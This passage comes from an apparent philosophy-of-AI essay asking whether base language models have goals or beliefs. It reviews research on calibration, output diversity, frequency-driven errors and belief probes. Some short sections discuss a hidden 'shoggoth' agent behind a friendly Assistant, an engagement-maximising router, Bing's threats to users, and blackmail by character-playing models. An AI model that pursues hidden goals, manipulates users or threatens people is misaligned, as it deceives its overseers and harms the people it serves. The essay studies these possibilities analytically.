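This reasoning gives an odd result when applied to fiction. If a novelist and a base model wrote the same story about David, word for word, the model's David would really want the job, but the novelist's David would want nothing, because the novelist's mind explains everything he does. Keeling and Street avoid the problem by limiting their claim to characters in conversations with users and setting aside fictional characters like Frodo. Their claim therefore covers a base model's characters when a person is typing the other half of a dialogue, but not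 when the model is writing a story on its own.

There is a simpler account of David. When we predict the next sentence of a biography of Napoleon, it helps to take the intentional stance toward him and consider what he wanted. This doesn't mean that the biographer wants to invade Russia or that Napoleon is present. In the same way, we can predict the base model's text by working out what someone in David's position would want, without attributing that desire to anything that exists.

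Some characters are too simple for it to be worth attributing goals to them. Keeling and Street accept that if a user tells a model "You are a pirate" and it produces the usual pirate talk, the instruction and the fact that the model predicts text are enough to explain the result.

Whether a character really wants something may matter little once its words have effects, since a blackmail letter, for example, does the same damage either way. Shanahan and colleagues note that when a system can send email, the difference between acting for itself and playing a character who acts for himself starts to look moot.

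### Views in 2026, from neutral engine to hidden agent

Marks and colleagues present the persona selection model, in which a network learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They are unsure how much of an AI assistant's behavior this explains, and they describe a range of views on whether anything besides the characters has goals.

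On the *operating system* view, nothing does. The network is a neutral engine for running simulations, and whatever agency appears in the text belongs to the people simulated. On the *shoggoth* view, the network is an alien agent that plays the Assistant for reasons of its own and might one day stop. (A shoggoth is a shapeless monster from the stories of H. P. Lovecraft, and people in AI often draw one wearing a friendly mask.)

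On the *router* view, which lies between them, post-training might add a simple mechanism for choosing which character to play. If developers trained a model to keep users talking, the mechanism could search for whichever character held a given user's attention, and so serve a goal that none of the characters had.

Marks and colleagues also consider other human-like sources of goals. A network might simulate an actor who in turn plays the Assistant, and they allow that even a pretrained model might do this. Or it might simulate a whole story with a direction of its own. In the television series *Breaking Bad*, a mild chemistry teacher gradually becomes a drug lord. If a model were writing a similar story about a helpful assistant, the assistant would have no plan to become corrupt, so foreseeing the change would require studying the implied author's purposes rather than the assistant's current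 desires.

Marks and colleagues say that people typically put pretrained models at the neutral end of the range. The training supports this, because a router needs some reward for choosing one character over another and pretraining doesn't provide one. The idea of a story with its own direction applies directly to base models, since they learn from stories, but the direction changes with the prompt, as the characters do.

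Strange or hostile completions are weak evidence for a hidden agent. Marks and colleagues imagine a character who says that water boils at 50°C. The author may have wanted the character to be wrong, or may not have known any better. The number would point to an agent with aims outside the story only if it served some other purpose, such as a coded message to readers. Shanahan and colleagues argue that a model trained on all kinds of human behavior can play unpleasant characters as well as pleasant ones, so the threats that Microsoft's Bing chatbot made to its users in February 2023 need not have revealed the base model's true nature. A hidden goal should bias completions the same way across unrelated prompts, and the base model showed no such bias in the coin-flip experiment that Marks and colleagues ran.

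In a footnote, they set aside what they call especially extreme views, on which even a pretrained model is already an agent that makes predictions for its own ends. If such an agent always predicted as well as it could, it would produce exactly the same completions as a neutral engine. Attributing ends to the model would then not help anyone predict its behavior, so by Dennett's criterion it would not have them. Someone who thinks desires are internal states could still suspect that the agent exists and will someday behave differently, but would have to look for it inside the network.

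## Predicting completions from the training objective and data

Attributing a goal to a base model has to yield better predictions than the best available from the design stance. The design-stance description "it continues text" lets us predict a good deal about a particular completion, once we are clear about what designed the model and what its training text contains.

### The training process as designer

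The programmers of a base model wrote a learning algorithm and chose the training text, but none of them decided that David should write Linda a lukewarm reference. The design stance can still be useful here because the designer need not be a programmer. Dennett also used it for designs that nobody planned, such as a plant's response to pruning. The training process designed the network in the same sense that evolution designed the plant.

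A network that sorts photographs is a simpler case. Nobody wrote its rules for recognizing a cat, but we can predict that it will label a new photograph of a cat correctly because training selected it for doing so. Saying that it wants to label the photograph correctly adds nothing to the prediction.

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) turned this way of thinking into a method, the teleological approach, for finding out what language models do well and badly. They illustrate it with an example from biology. Clark's nutcrackers bury thousands of seeds a year and have to find them months later. Their relatives, scrub jays, rely much less on buried seeds. So we would expect nutcrackers to have better spatial memory, and experiments have found that they do.

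Applying the method to a network means identifying the task it was trained on, the examples used in training, and the computations it can perform. For a base model, these are next-token prediction, a huge sample of mostly internet text, and whatever a transformer can compute. McCoy and colleagues call the training task the system's goal, but their predictions depend only on training having selected for performance on that task, and would be the same whether or not the model wants to predict the next token.

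The method also predicts mistakes. Our skeleton evolved for walking on four legs, which helps explain why walking on two gives people back pain. A next-token predictor used for another task should likewise make errors that can be explained only by its original task.

### Errors that follow common text

McCoy and colleagues predicted that language models would do better when the right answer is a common sort of text, even on tasks where frequency should be irrelevant. Their argument uses Bayes' rule:

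$$P(\text{output}\mid\text{input})\propto P(\text{input}\mid\text{output})\,P(\text{output})$$

Suppose the input is a sentence in a simple cipher and the output is the decoded sentence. Only one sentence fits the cipher, so for a perfect decoder the first factor on the right alone determines the answer. A network estimates that factor imperfectly, so several candidates remain plausible, and the second factor then favors the most common one.

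For example, a model's reading of the cipher might favor "their names were chanted" over "their names were changed" by three to one. If the second phrase is ten times as common in text, the overall odds favor it by ten to three, and the model gives the wrong answer a probability of about 77%. GPT-4 made this mistake with a sentence in which names were chanted for security reasons, writing "changed" instead of "chanted".

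The journal version, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), tested five models on eleven tasks. One task was to decode a cipher that shifts each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. People on the internet often use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers, and shifts of 1 and 3 are also fairly common. GPT-4 decoded at least half of the messages with each of those three shifts, and fewer than 3% with any of the other 22. With a shift of 13, it was right 51% of the time when the answer was a likely sentence and 13% when it was unlikely. When asked to swap each "a" or "the" with the word before it, GPT-4 scored 83% if the result was a likely sentence and 2% if it was very unlikely.

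Given a message about a professor who founded a newspaper, encoded with a shift of 10, GPT-4 wrongly answered with the opening of Hamlet's "To be, or not to be" speech. One would expect this error from a predictor that can't decode its input and falls back on text that is common in its training data.

The intentional stance makes poor predictions here. If we attribute to GPT-4 a desire to decode the message and a belief about how shift ciphers work, we would predict similar scores on shifts of 12 and 13, because anyone who can move letters back 13 places can move them back 12. We could repair the interpretation by saying that GPT-4 understands only three of the shifts, but to know which three, we would need to look at how often each one appears on the internet.

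These results are out of date as a guide to what models can do. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on OpenAI's o1, which had extra training in working through problems step by step. It did nearly as well on rare versions of the tasks as on common ones, but a gap reappeared when the tasks were harder. Although o1 was much more capable than the earlier models, its accuracy still depended on how likely the answer was. On the cipher, accuracy rose from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely.

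All of these models had been through post-training, so the results concern base models only indirectly. More recently, *FreqBLiMP* (2026) tested base models directly and found that every one gave grammatical sentences lower probabilities when they contained rarer words. This is unsurprising, and it concerns probabilities rather than mistakes.

A more revealing test is to see what a model predicts when it has little to go on. Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, found that models fall back on how common each token is in general. They separated each prediction into two parts:

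$$P(w\mid\text{context})\propto P_{\text{general}}(w)^{\lambda}\times L_{\text{context}}(w)$$

The first part depends on how common the token *w* is in text overall, the second depends on the context, and λ is the weight on the first part. Suppose one token is a hundred times as common as another and the context favors neither. The model gives the common token a hundred times the probability of the other if λ is 1, ten times if λ is 0.5, and the same probability if λ is 0.

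In the models that Liu and colleagues measured, λ was high at the start of a Wikipedia passage and fell as the passage supplied more clues. It stayed high when they shuffled the tokens, so the fall came from the information in the text, not its length. When they switched to a different article after 100 or 200 tokens, λ jumped and then fell again. Larger models generally relied less on overall frequency, and λ dropped slightly below zero in one 70-billion-parameter model. The pattern was absent from untrained networks and appeared early in training, as we would expect if training is the designer.

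### Calibration before and after post-training

We can also predict a base model's confidence from its training objective. A forecaster is calibrated if events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Log loss rewards calibration because stating the true probability gives the lowest expected loss. If a model gives its top answer a probability of 0.7 on a large group of questions but is right on only 60% of them, lowering that probability to 0.6 would reduce its loss. This adjustment is simple, so pretraining should produce it.

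Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, tested whether models are calibrated on the meaning of an answer as well as on single tokens. A model might answer "Paris" or "It's Paris" when asked for the capital of France, and pretraining doesn't explicitly add the probabilities of the two answers together. For each question, they sampled 50 answers, grouped the ones that meant the same, and took the share in the largest group as the model's confidence. They then checked how often that group's answer was right.

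They made three predictions from their theory. Base models should be calibrated when they answer directly, whether in a word or a sentence. Post-training with reinforcement learning or similar methods could break the calibration, because those methods don't minimize log loss. Having the model reason step by step could also break it, because the theory requires a model to estimate its likely answers before it starts writing, and on a hard problem it usually can't do that until it has reasoned through the problem.

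More than 650 evaluations, on models with between half a billion and 72 billion parameters, supported this. Nearly all the base models, including the smallest, were well calibrated when they answered directly. Many post-trained models were overconfident. Base models that reasoned through mathematics problems were underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right, but its share of the samples was much lower than its accuracy.

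The base version of Mistral 7B and a version further trained on example conversations, still with log loss, were both fairly well calibrated. A third version, which was also trained on preferences between answers with a different objective, was much worse calibrated. So the change of objective seems to matter more than the change from documents to conversations. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) suggests that one reason for overconfidence is that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so developers who train for high scores end up rewarding guesses.

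Nakkiran and colleagues proved that a model is perfectly calibrated if and only if no improvement of a certain simple kind remains, but they assumed without proof that pretraining finds such improvements. Still, they used the training objective to predict both where calibration would hold and where it might fail. No one has predicted as much by attributing a goal to the model.

Calibration also counts against one goal in particular, a desire to answer correctly. As with the 70 to 30 split between "yes" and "no", a network that wanted to be right could put all the probability on the likelier answer, and would then score 70%. A calibrated model's sampled answers are right only 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%, of the time. (A desire to give accurate probabilities would fit, but it makes the same predictions as the design stance.)

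### The variety of completions

A base model's completions should vary about as much as real documents with the same opening. *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compared base models from the Llama 2 and OLMo families with versions post-trained on human feedback.

Li and colleagues first measured how well each model predicted text from nine collections, including web pages, Wikipedia, recent news stories and conversations with assistants. The post-trained models did worse than their base models on every kind of text, even the conversations, which resembled the post-training data. They then trained all the models further on text from each collection, and the gap remained.

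They also sampled 100 completions of each of 80 short prompts. For a typical prompt, the post-trained models' most common run of ten words or word pieces appeared in 60 of the 100 completions. When asked about the differences between Python and JavaScript, a post-trained model used the same long phrases in the same order nearly every time. Base models' completions shared no such sequence of phrases, even though the researchers had adjusted the sampling so that both kinds of model used about equally varied wording overall.

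Li and colleagues think these phrases work as an outline. An agent needs to rely on what it will do later in order to write something long and coherent or pursue any goal, while a predictor has to spread its probability across the ways the text could plausibly continue. They suspect that a model of limited size can't be excellent at both acting and predicting.

If they are right, base models lack something that agents need. But the repeated phrases are weak evidence that the post-trained models have goals, because repeating the same words in the same circumstances could equally be a habit. Someone with a goal typically reaches it by different routes when circumstances differ.

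Later work mostly confirms the difference in variety. *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics* (2026) cites Yang and Holtzman's measurement that the number of plausible next steps fell from about 12 in base models to about 1.2 after post-training. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) found that the base version of Llama 3 8B gave about three times as many distinct answers to open-ended requests as the post-trained version. Another model, used as a judge, rated the post-trained version's answers about six times as high, so some of the lost variety was probably low-quality answers.

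West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, asked versions of Llama 3.1 for a random whole number from 0 to 10. The post-trained versions strongly favored 7, as people do. The base models chose much more evenly, though they also picked 7 most often. But when the models wrote ten numbers in a row, some of the larger post-trained versions used the eleven numbers more evenly than the base model did, partly because they avoided repeats, which occur in truly random sequences.

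It isn't obvious which of these results the design stance predicts. A base model should strongly favor 7 if it treats the request for a random number as text about people choosing numbers, but it should produce each number about equally often if it treats the request as text followed by a computer program's output. Both kinds of text exist, so a prediction from the training data is only as good as our guess about which kind the model will take the prompt to be.

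West and Potts also had the models play hide-and-seek against a program that could see their probabilities and searched the most likely hiding place. The larger base model won 75.5% of its rounds, while Meta's post-trained version won 31%. The base model's choices were more spread out and so harder to predict, which explains its higher score more simply than a stronger desire to win would.

### The prompt as evidence about the document

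To make specific predictions from the design stance, we have to treat the prompt as evidence about what kind of document it comes from. Treating it this way also explains why a few examples can change what a base model does without changing the network.

Suppose that four out of five documents containing a question like the one about the country south of Rwanda are bare lists of questions, and the fifth gives answers. The odds that an answer comes next are then one to four. If another question and its answer come before this one, and such a pair is ten times as likely in a document that gives answers, the odds rise to ten to four, a probability of about 71%. A second such pair raises them to 100 to four, or about 96%.

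Marks and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain why a prompt with fourteen sample conversations gets helpful replies from a base model. The reasoning also predicts that wrong answers in the examples would make another wrong answer more likely, because the document would look like the work of someone who gets things wrong. A model that wanted to inform its reader would have no reason to copy the errors.

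The kind of document a prompt seems to come from can affect the completion even after post-training. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 only the words "Please write me a poem about cats". The model continued them as text stored inside a Jupyter notebook, a file that programmers use to keep code, notes and results together. It closed a quotation mark and some brackets, then listed settings such as the name and version of a programming language.

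From the design stance, we would expect the model to continue a document containing the words of the prompt, because post-training had mostly taught it to reply within a chat format and the prompt was not in that format. If we instead attributed to the model a desire to help whoever wrote the prompt, we would expect a poem.

But hardly anyone would have predicted the notebook beforehand. A list of writing exercises or a forum post would have seemed at least as likely, and another sample might well have been one of those. Predictions from the design stance are much better once the first few symbols have appeared, because notebook files all end in nearly the same way.

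### Apt replies and particular replies

The cat poem illustrates Frankish's point that the design stance lets us predict that a chatbot's reply will be appropriate, but not what it will be. To predict the reply itself, he thinks, we have to treat the prompt as meaningful and the chatbot as having beliefs about what it means. He asks us to imagine a model trained on a language we can't read. We could be confident that its replies would be appropriate and still have no idea what they would be.

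His example shows that we need to understand the language, but not that we need to attribute beliefs or desires to the model. The training text is part of the design, and someone who can't read it is like a biologist predicting an animal's behavior without knowing where it lives. Once we can read the text, we can often predict what comes next without supposing that the text believes anything, as we did with the biography of Napoleon.

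Frankish's questions about Balzac's wedding are harder to deal with. ChatGPT denied that Balzac was in Rome on his wedding day, and said that his bride was in Berdychiv too. Perhaps no document contains those exact exchanges. Someone using the design stance can reply that documents that mention a wedding in Berdychiv don't go on to put the groom in Rome. That prediction is right, but we reach it by thinking about weddings and what an informed writer would say, not by consulting statistics about text.

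Nobody can read trillions of words of training text, let alone count which words follow which. If the design stance required this, Frankish would be right that it can't feasibly be used to predict particular replies.

### The intentional stance toward authors

There is a cheaper method. We can predict that the model will continue a document as its author would, and then use the intentional stance to work out what the author would write. This is Andreas's average over possible writers again, except that the prompt now tells us how likely each writer is. If *a* stands for a possible kind of author,

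$$P(\text{completion}\mid\text{prompt})=\sum_a P(a\mid\text{prompt})\,P(\text{completion}\mid a,\text{prompt})$$

The first factor in the sum is a judgment about the document, and we estimate the second by considering what such an author believes and wants. We combine them this way because we take the design stance toward the model.

We do something similar with simpler machines. To predict what the recording of a trial will contain an hour from now, a lawyer thinks about what the next witness wants to hide. The recorder has no such wish, and the lawyer expects it to reproduce whatever people say near it, perhaps with a few words missing when somebody stands too far from the microphone.

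The trial has a real witness, whereas nobody is writing the rest of a base model's document. But we can take the intentional stance toward a type of person as well as an individual. A chess coach can say what a beginner would play in a position without having a particular beginner in mind.

A more serious objection is that the design stance was supposed to compete with the intentional stance, but this method relies on the intentional stance for its most detailed predictions. The objection succeeds if we are comparing the two as ways of *thinking*, because a person who refused to consider anyone's beliefs or desires would be bad at predicting completions of letters, arguments and stories.

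However, the argument about base models works only if the goals are the model's own. A begging letter expresses its author's desire for money, and that desire no more belongs to the model than the witness's secret belongs to the recorder.

Treating the model as the author, without using the design stance, works for the middle of a long letter by one person, where the two methods give nearly identical predictions. It fails where the type of document matters more than anyone's purposes, as with the settings at the end of a notebook. It also fails when the evidence fits several possible authors, because the model's completions then vary in a way that no single author's would.

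We can also use the design stance to predict where the model will fall short of the author. In one of Frankish's trials, ChatGPT wrote that Balzac had married in Paris. An informed, honest biographer would not have written that. But "Paris" is very common in texts about French novelists, and a predictor that has only weakly learned an obscure fact should favor common answers. That may not be why ChatGPT made the mistake, but the cipher experiments give us reason to expect mistakes of this kind.

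### One prompt under both descriptions

Suppose we give a base model this opening: "Dear Mr. Hollis, Thank you for applying for the post of head gardener. We received more than ninety applications, and the standard was very high."

From the design stance, we first identify the kind of document. It looks like an employer's letter to an applicant, and it may come from a web page of sample letters. We then consider the employer, who has one job to give and wants to turn down most applicants without offending them or giving them grounds for a complaint. So we predict a refusal with vague reasons and good wishes for the future. Some such letters invite the applicant to an interview instead, and we will assume for illustration that one in ten does.

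The rival description attributes a desire to the model. The most natural candidate is that it wants to let Mr. Hollis down gently.

| What we want to predict | The model continues such documents | The model wants to let Mr. Hollis down gently |
|---|---|---|
| The usual next sentence | A polite refusal | A polite refusal |
| 100 separate completions | About 90 refusals and 10 invitations | 100 refusals |
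| What follows the signature | The end of the text, or another sample letter | Nothing in particular |
| A new prompt that opens Mr. Hollis's angry reply | More anger, in his voice | An attempt to calm him down |

Both descriptions predict the usual next sentence, so a single polite refusal would not help us choose between them. Their predictions differ when we sample many times, let the text continue, or change the prompt.

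A defender of the second description could say that the model has not decided whether to refuse Mr. Hollis but leans nine to one toward refusing. That ratio, however, comes from how often real letters refuse people. The defender could add that the model also wants to express Mr. Hollis's anger when it writes as him, but we infer that desire by considering Mr. Hollis, which the first description already lets us do. With these changes, the two descriptions predict the same completions, but under the second we have to add a new desire for each new letter, when under the first we would only have to consider a new author.

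## Attributing beliefs to a base model without attributing desires

Attributing a desire to the model did not help us predict the letter to Mr. Hollis, but attributing beliefs might help. *Making the “stance” explicit* recommends treating base models as having beliefs but not goals. It bases this advice on experience of using the models and gives no example. If the advice is right, a base model could have beliefs by Dennett's criterion without having desires.

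### What a belief helps us predict

Suppose a small base model continues an encyclopedia entry on Australia by naming Sydney as the capital, instead of Canberra, nearly every time we sample. If we attribute to the model a belief that Sydney is the capital, we can predict what it will write in documents that otherwise have little in common. It will write that a new ambassador presents her credentials in Sydney, give "Sydney" in the answer key to a quiz, and have a school party that wants to see Parliament book a hotel there.

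Someone who knew only how developers trained the model would expect Canberra in most of these documents. We could explain the error afterwards from the design stance, since Sydney appears more often in text. But attributing the belief leads us to expect the same error in the hotel booking, and we didn't have to suppose that the model wants anything.

These predictions could fail if a network learned a separate habit for each kind of document. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty, cites evidence that once a model has learned where the Eiffel Tower is, it uses the fact consistently across prompts. It also found that larger models more often gave consistent answers to related questions. But Berglund and colleagues, whom Goldstein and Levinstein cite, found that models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A". A person who believes that Canberra is the capital of Australia also believes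 that the capital of Australia is Canberra, so attributing ordinary beliefs to those models would give wrong predictions.

A stricter test is to change one belief and see what else changes. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021) examined whether such a change correctly updates the beliefs that follow from it and leaves unrelated ones alone. If we changed our model's belief about the capital to Canberra, the model should move the school party to a different hotel but still put the Opera House in Sydney.

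A network that plays the board game Othello is a simpler case. Goldstein and Levinstein describe how Li and colleagues trained it only on lists of moves, without giving it the rules or a view of the board. A second program could classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty from the network's internal activity, with an error rate of 1.7%. Saying that the network believes a certain square is black helps us predict which moves it will treat as legal, and we don't have to add that it wants to win.

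### Why beliefs seem to need desires

For Dennett, a system's behavior is evidence of its beliefs only given its desires. Goldstein and Levinstein quote the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who defines belief and desire in terms of each other. To desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. To believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if it, and one's other beliefs, were true.

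The definition of belief fails if the model has no desires, because any completion would then trivially satisfy all of them. The model would count as believing that Australia's capital is Sydney, that it is Canberra, and that Australia has no capital.

Dennett's rule for attributing beliefs has the same problem, because it covers only truths relevant to the system's interests. If a base model has no interests, we can't use the rule to decide which of the enormous number of truths in its training text to attribute to it as beliefs.

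We can usually guess an animal's desires. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, by Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, points out that feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating account for most of what animals do, so we can infer an animal's beliefs from its behavior. We are unsure of both the beliefs and the desires of a language model.

### The task as a stand-in for a desire

One reply is that a fixed task can take the place of a desire when we predict behavior from beliefs. If we say that a satnav believes the old bridge is still open, we can predict that it will send drivers over the bridge to anywhere on the far bank. This prediction doesn't require a theory of what the satnav wants, because the driver chooses the destination and the manufacturer chose the task of finding a route.

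For a base model, the prompt establishes the kind of document, and pretraining establishes the task of continuing it. We can then adapt Stalnaker's definition: a model believes a proposition if it is disposed to produce continuations that would be accurate if the proposition were true. This definition correctly implies that our model believes Sydney is the capital, because it puts the ambassador's arrival ceremony there, as a well-informed account would if Sydney were the capital.

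A follower of Dennett could object that this brings back the goal of next-token prediction. They could argue that the best interpretation of the model includes beliefs, but we can predict the model's output from those beliefs only if we also attribute a desire to continue the text accurately, so the best interpretation includes that desire too.

This objection is fair, but it supports attributing only a desire for accuracy, which adds nothing to the design stance. Even good evidence that a model has beliefs does not support attributing any richer goal to it.

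If the model's task is to continue text, perhaps it has beliefs only about which words follow which, and none about Australia. According to *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024), this confuses what training selects for with how a system achieves it. People came to track the truth about many things as a by-product of evolution. Similarly, a model can predict a physics textbook better if it represents some physics. Attributing a belief about Australia's capital to the model is also much shorter than listing the words that follow "Parliament" in every kind of document.

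### Inferring a degree of belief from a model's answers

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Alex Smolin and Bryan Wilder, September 2026) is the most direct test of whether beliefs predict what language models do. It tests whether a single number, a model's degree of belief in some claim, can account for the model's answers to many different questions.

The researchers used 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, the model read a patient's profile and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. The second used transcripts of Werewolf, a party game in which players try to work out which of them is secretly a werewolf. In the third, the model predicted which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result.

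For every case, each model answered 16 prompts. In three, it had to give the likelihood of the claim as a number, a range or a verbal rating. In the other 13, it had to make a decision. One of these was a plain question, such as whether to screen the patient. The others included a threshold, a bet, or a statement of how much worse one kind of mistake was than the other. Smolin and Wilder matched these prompts so that they called for the same decision. For example, a rule to screen anyone whose chance of disease is at least 20% matches a bet that wins four points if the patient is ill and loses one otherwise, because the bet's expected gain at 20% is 0.2 × 4 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.

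They then assumed that each case has a hidden degree of belief *z*, between 0 and 1. For a yes-or-no decision, their formula amounts to

$$\frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{no})}=\left(\frac{z/(1-z)}{c/(1-c)}\right)^{\beta}$$

*c* is the degree of belief at which the model is equally likely to answer yes or no, and *β*, which must be positive, measures how sharply its answers change around that point. If *c* is 0.2 and *β* is 2, a model with a degree of belief of 0.5 answers yes about 94% of the time, and one with a degree of belief of 0.1 does so about 16% of the time. Each prompt has its own *c* and *β*, but all 16 share the same *z*.

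To test the formula, Smolin and Wilder set aside a fifth of the cases. For each of these, they inferred *z* from the three judgments of likelihood and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then inferred *z* from the decisions and used it to predict the judgments. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly 80 to 95% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and accounted for about 60 to 90% of the variation in the answers. Less capable models did much worse, and performance broadly rose with a general index of capability. Giving each case two hidden numbers instead of one made no detectable difference.

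The formula also predicted the strongest models' answers when Smolin and Wilder fitted it on two domains and applied it to the third. For the best models, the stated probability alone gave over 90% of the predictive performance of all the answers combined. Weaker models often needed to be more confident to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision that was worded differently.

That last result shows why it helps to use many prompts. A model that turns down a good bet might have a low degree of belief or an aversion to betting, and we can't tell which from a single answer. A low degree of belief should affect all 16 answers, whereas an aversion to betting should affect only the answers about bets.

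The experiment also avoids the problem of unknown desires, because the instructions specify what the model should aim for. This is good evidence that researchers can predict a system's answers from its beliefs before working out its desires. But this approach works only if the model follows instructions.

### Repeating the experiment on base models

None of the nine models was a base model in the sense used here. They were three sizes of Google's Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B, DeepSeek V3.2, GLM-5, and two versions of GPT-5.6 (Luna and Terra). Smolin and Wilder use "base model" to mean a network's parameters, as opposed to one particular conversation with it. They prompt the models to reason and then answer in a fixed format, and a base model might respond to such a prompt by writing another exam question.

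The results may not apply to base models. Pretraining probably gave the tested models most of their information about kidney disease, but post-training may have taught them to make decisions that fit their stated probabilities.

To run the test on a base model, the experimenter would have to turn the instructions into documents. One could be a clinic's log that gives each earlier patient's estimated risk and the staff's decision, with everyone at or above 20% screened. The experimenter would then add a new patient and read the probabilities the model gives to "screened" and "not screened". Reading probabilities would avoid one practical problem with the original experiment, in which 37% of Llama 3.1 70B's Werewolf cases had to be discarded because at least one answer was not in the required format.

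However, the formula would have to be read differently. A base model that gives "screened" a probability of 0.7 may be predicting that 70% of clinics would screen such a patient. Its answers would then change only gradually with *z*, but this wouldn't show that its beliefs were incoherent.

The experimenter would also have to vary the implied author, for example by describing the same patient in a specialist's letter, a medical student's notes and an insurance form. If one value of *z* predicts the completions of all three documents, after allowing for each author's caution, we have reason to attribute the belief to the network. If the value has to be different for each author, the beliefs are better attributed to the implied authors.

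### Beliefs that change with the text

Even in post-trained models, a change of context can change what a model appears to believe. Smolin and Wilder had two of their models reason about the same case several times and then state a probability. About half of the variation in the stated probabilities depended on which piece of reasoning the model had just written.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda told Google's Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and found it very difficult to get Gemini to drop the claim. They also gave it invented scenarios from MASK, including one in which the model is a Secret Service agent hiding a security breach from the President. In these scenarios, Gemini nearly always gave its real identity once they told it to stop role-playing. They conclude that the Qwen prompt probably changed what Gemini believed about itself, while the scenarios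 only gave it a role to play. Telling Gemini to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect as telling it that it was Qwen, which suggests that the Qwen result was not just obedience to instructions.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda also point out that a model in an ordinary conversation does nothing except produce text. If a man tells you that the ice on a pond is safe and then walks around the pond, you can tell that he doesn't believe it. When a model asserts something in one conversation and denies it in another, we have no action to help us choose between the two statements. They suggest studying models that can use tools, since those models' actions can contradict what they say.

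Both problems are worse for a base model. It has no usual identity to return to, and a request to stop role-playing is just more text to continue. It will also write "Sydney" in a confused tourist's dialogue even if it has an accurate belief about Australia's capital, and it will continue a flat-earth pamphlet with more arguments for a flat earth. A false completion is therefore weak evidence of a false belief.

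We can avoid part of this problem by choosing texts in which the facts matter regardless of what the characters think. Suppose the tourist gets into a taxi at Sydney airport and asks for Parliament House, where the national parliament sits. If the driver laughs and tells her it's in Canberra, the model is drawing on the right fact even though the tourist's lines contradict it. This is the closest thing in a base model's output to the man walking around the pond. A quiz with deliberately wrong answers works similarly, because a model can reliably avoid the right answer only if something in it distinguishes that answer from the others.

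A base model is in one respect easier to interpret than a post-trained one. Post-training teaches a model to please people, refuse some requests and obey instructions, and any of these can make it say something it doesn't believe. With a base model, we mainly have to allow for the implied author, whom we can change by changing the prompt. If the model's completions depend on the same fact across many implied authors, after we allow for what each would know and want to say, we can attribute belief in that fact to the model.

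This works best where well-informed authors disagree with ignorant ones. If every textbook repeats the same mistake, it is hard to think of a completion that would show whether the model believes the mistake or only believes that experts accept it.

### Looking for beliefs inside the network

Herrmann and Levinstein suggest looking inside the network, since the usual ways of finding out what people believe don't work on a language model. For example, we can pay people by a scoring rule that rewards honest forecasts, but a model has no use for money. (Pretraining does score a model's forecasts by such a rule, log loss. But those forecasts are about how likely "Sydney" is to come next, not how likely Sydney is to be the capital.)

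Researchers usually look for beliefs with a probe, a small separate program that uses some of the network's internal activity to predict whether a sentence is true. Herrmann and Levinstein set four conditions for calling what the probe finds a belief, and a representation can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree.

| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | The representation marks mostly true sentences as true, on subjects where the model should know the answer |
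| Coherence | It gives matching verdicts on rephrased sentences, and consistent ones on "A", "not A" and "A and B" |
| Uniformity | It works in the same way across different subjects |
| Use | The model relies on it, as one relies on a belief, in producing its output |

Accuracy and coherence are not enough to show that a probe has found a model's beliefs. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes that did well on sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France". When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences containing "not", the probes' accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40 and 60%, so the probes had not picked up truth in general. A probe could also pass tests of both accuracy and coherence by picking up what most Westerners believe, because those beliefs are fairly coherent and largely true on the settled questions that researchers can use for testing.

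The evidence that models represent truth uniformly is mixed. Marks and Tegmark found that models sometimes represented truth differently even for positive and negative statements about the same cities. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) reports that Bürger and colleagues later found two truth-related patterns, one of which carries over to new topics.

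Researchers test whether a model uses a representation by altering the representation and checking how the output changes. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine changing a model's activity so that it represents "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false. If the model then recommends taking a newspaper out in the rain, it was probably using the representation as a belief.

Herrmann and Levinstein note that true beliefs help a liar as much as an honest person, so we can't say how a change of belief should affect a system's output unless we know what the system is trying to achieve. This is easier with a base model because we know its task is to predict text. If we altered its representation of Australia's capital, its continuations of an honest atlas and a liar's letter should change in different ways, and we could predict both changes from what each writer would write.

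Herrmann and Levinstein accept that on many theories of belief, including Dennett's, a network could fail these tests and still have beliefs. They defend uniformity partly because it makes beliefs easier for researchers to find.

Friedman and Duede doubt that probes can identify beliefs without a much wider study of behavior. They distinguish believing something from accepting it, which means treating it as true for some purpose. For example, a barrister may accept for the length of a trial that her client is innocent without believing it. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same across contexts, while what a person accepts changes with what is at stake. But both guide what people do and are fairly coherent, so researchers using existing probes could easily mistake one for the other.

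This distinction matters a great deal for base models because they go along with the premises of whatever they are continuing. A model that writes about a ghost in a ghost story does not thereby believe in ghosts. Better evidence would be whether it also gives ghosts as causes of death when it writes coroners' reports. Friedman and Duede want researchers to establish what a model does across many contexts before interpreting its parts. They borrow a comparison from neuroscience, that nobody would discover flight by studying an ostrich feather on its own. They have conversations in mind, but for a base model the obvious counterpart is a wide range of documents.

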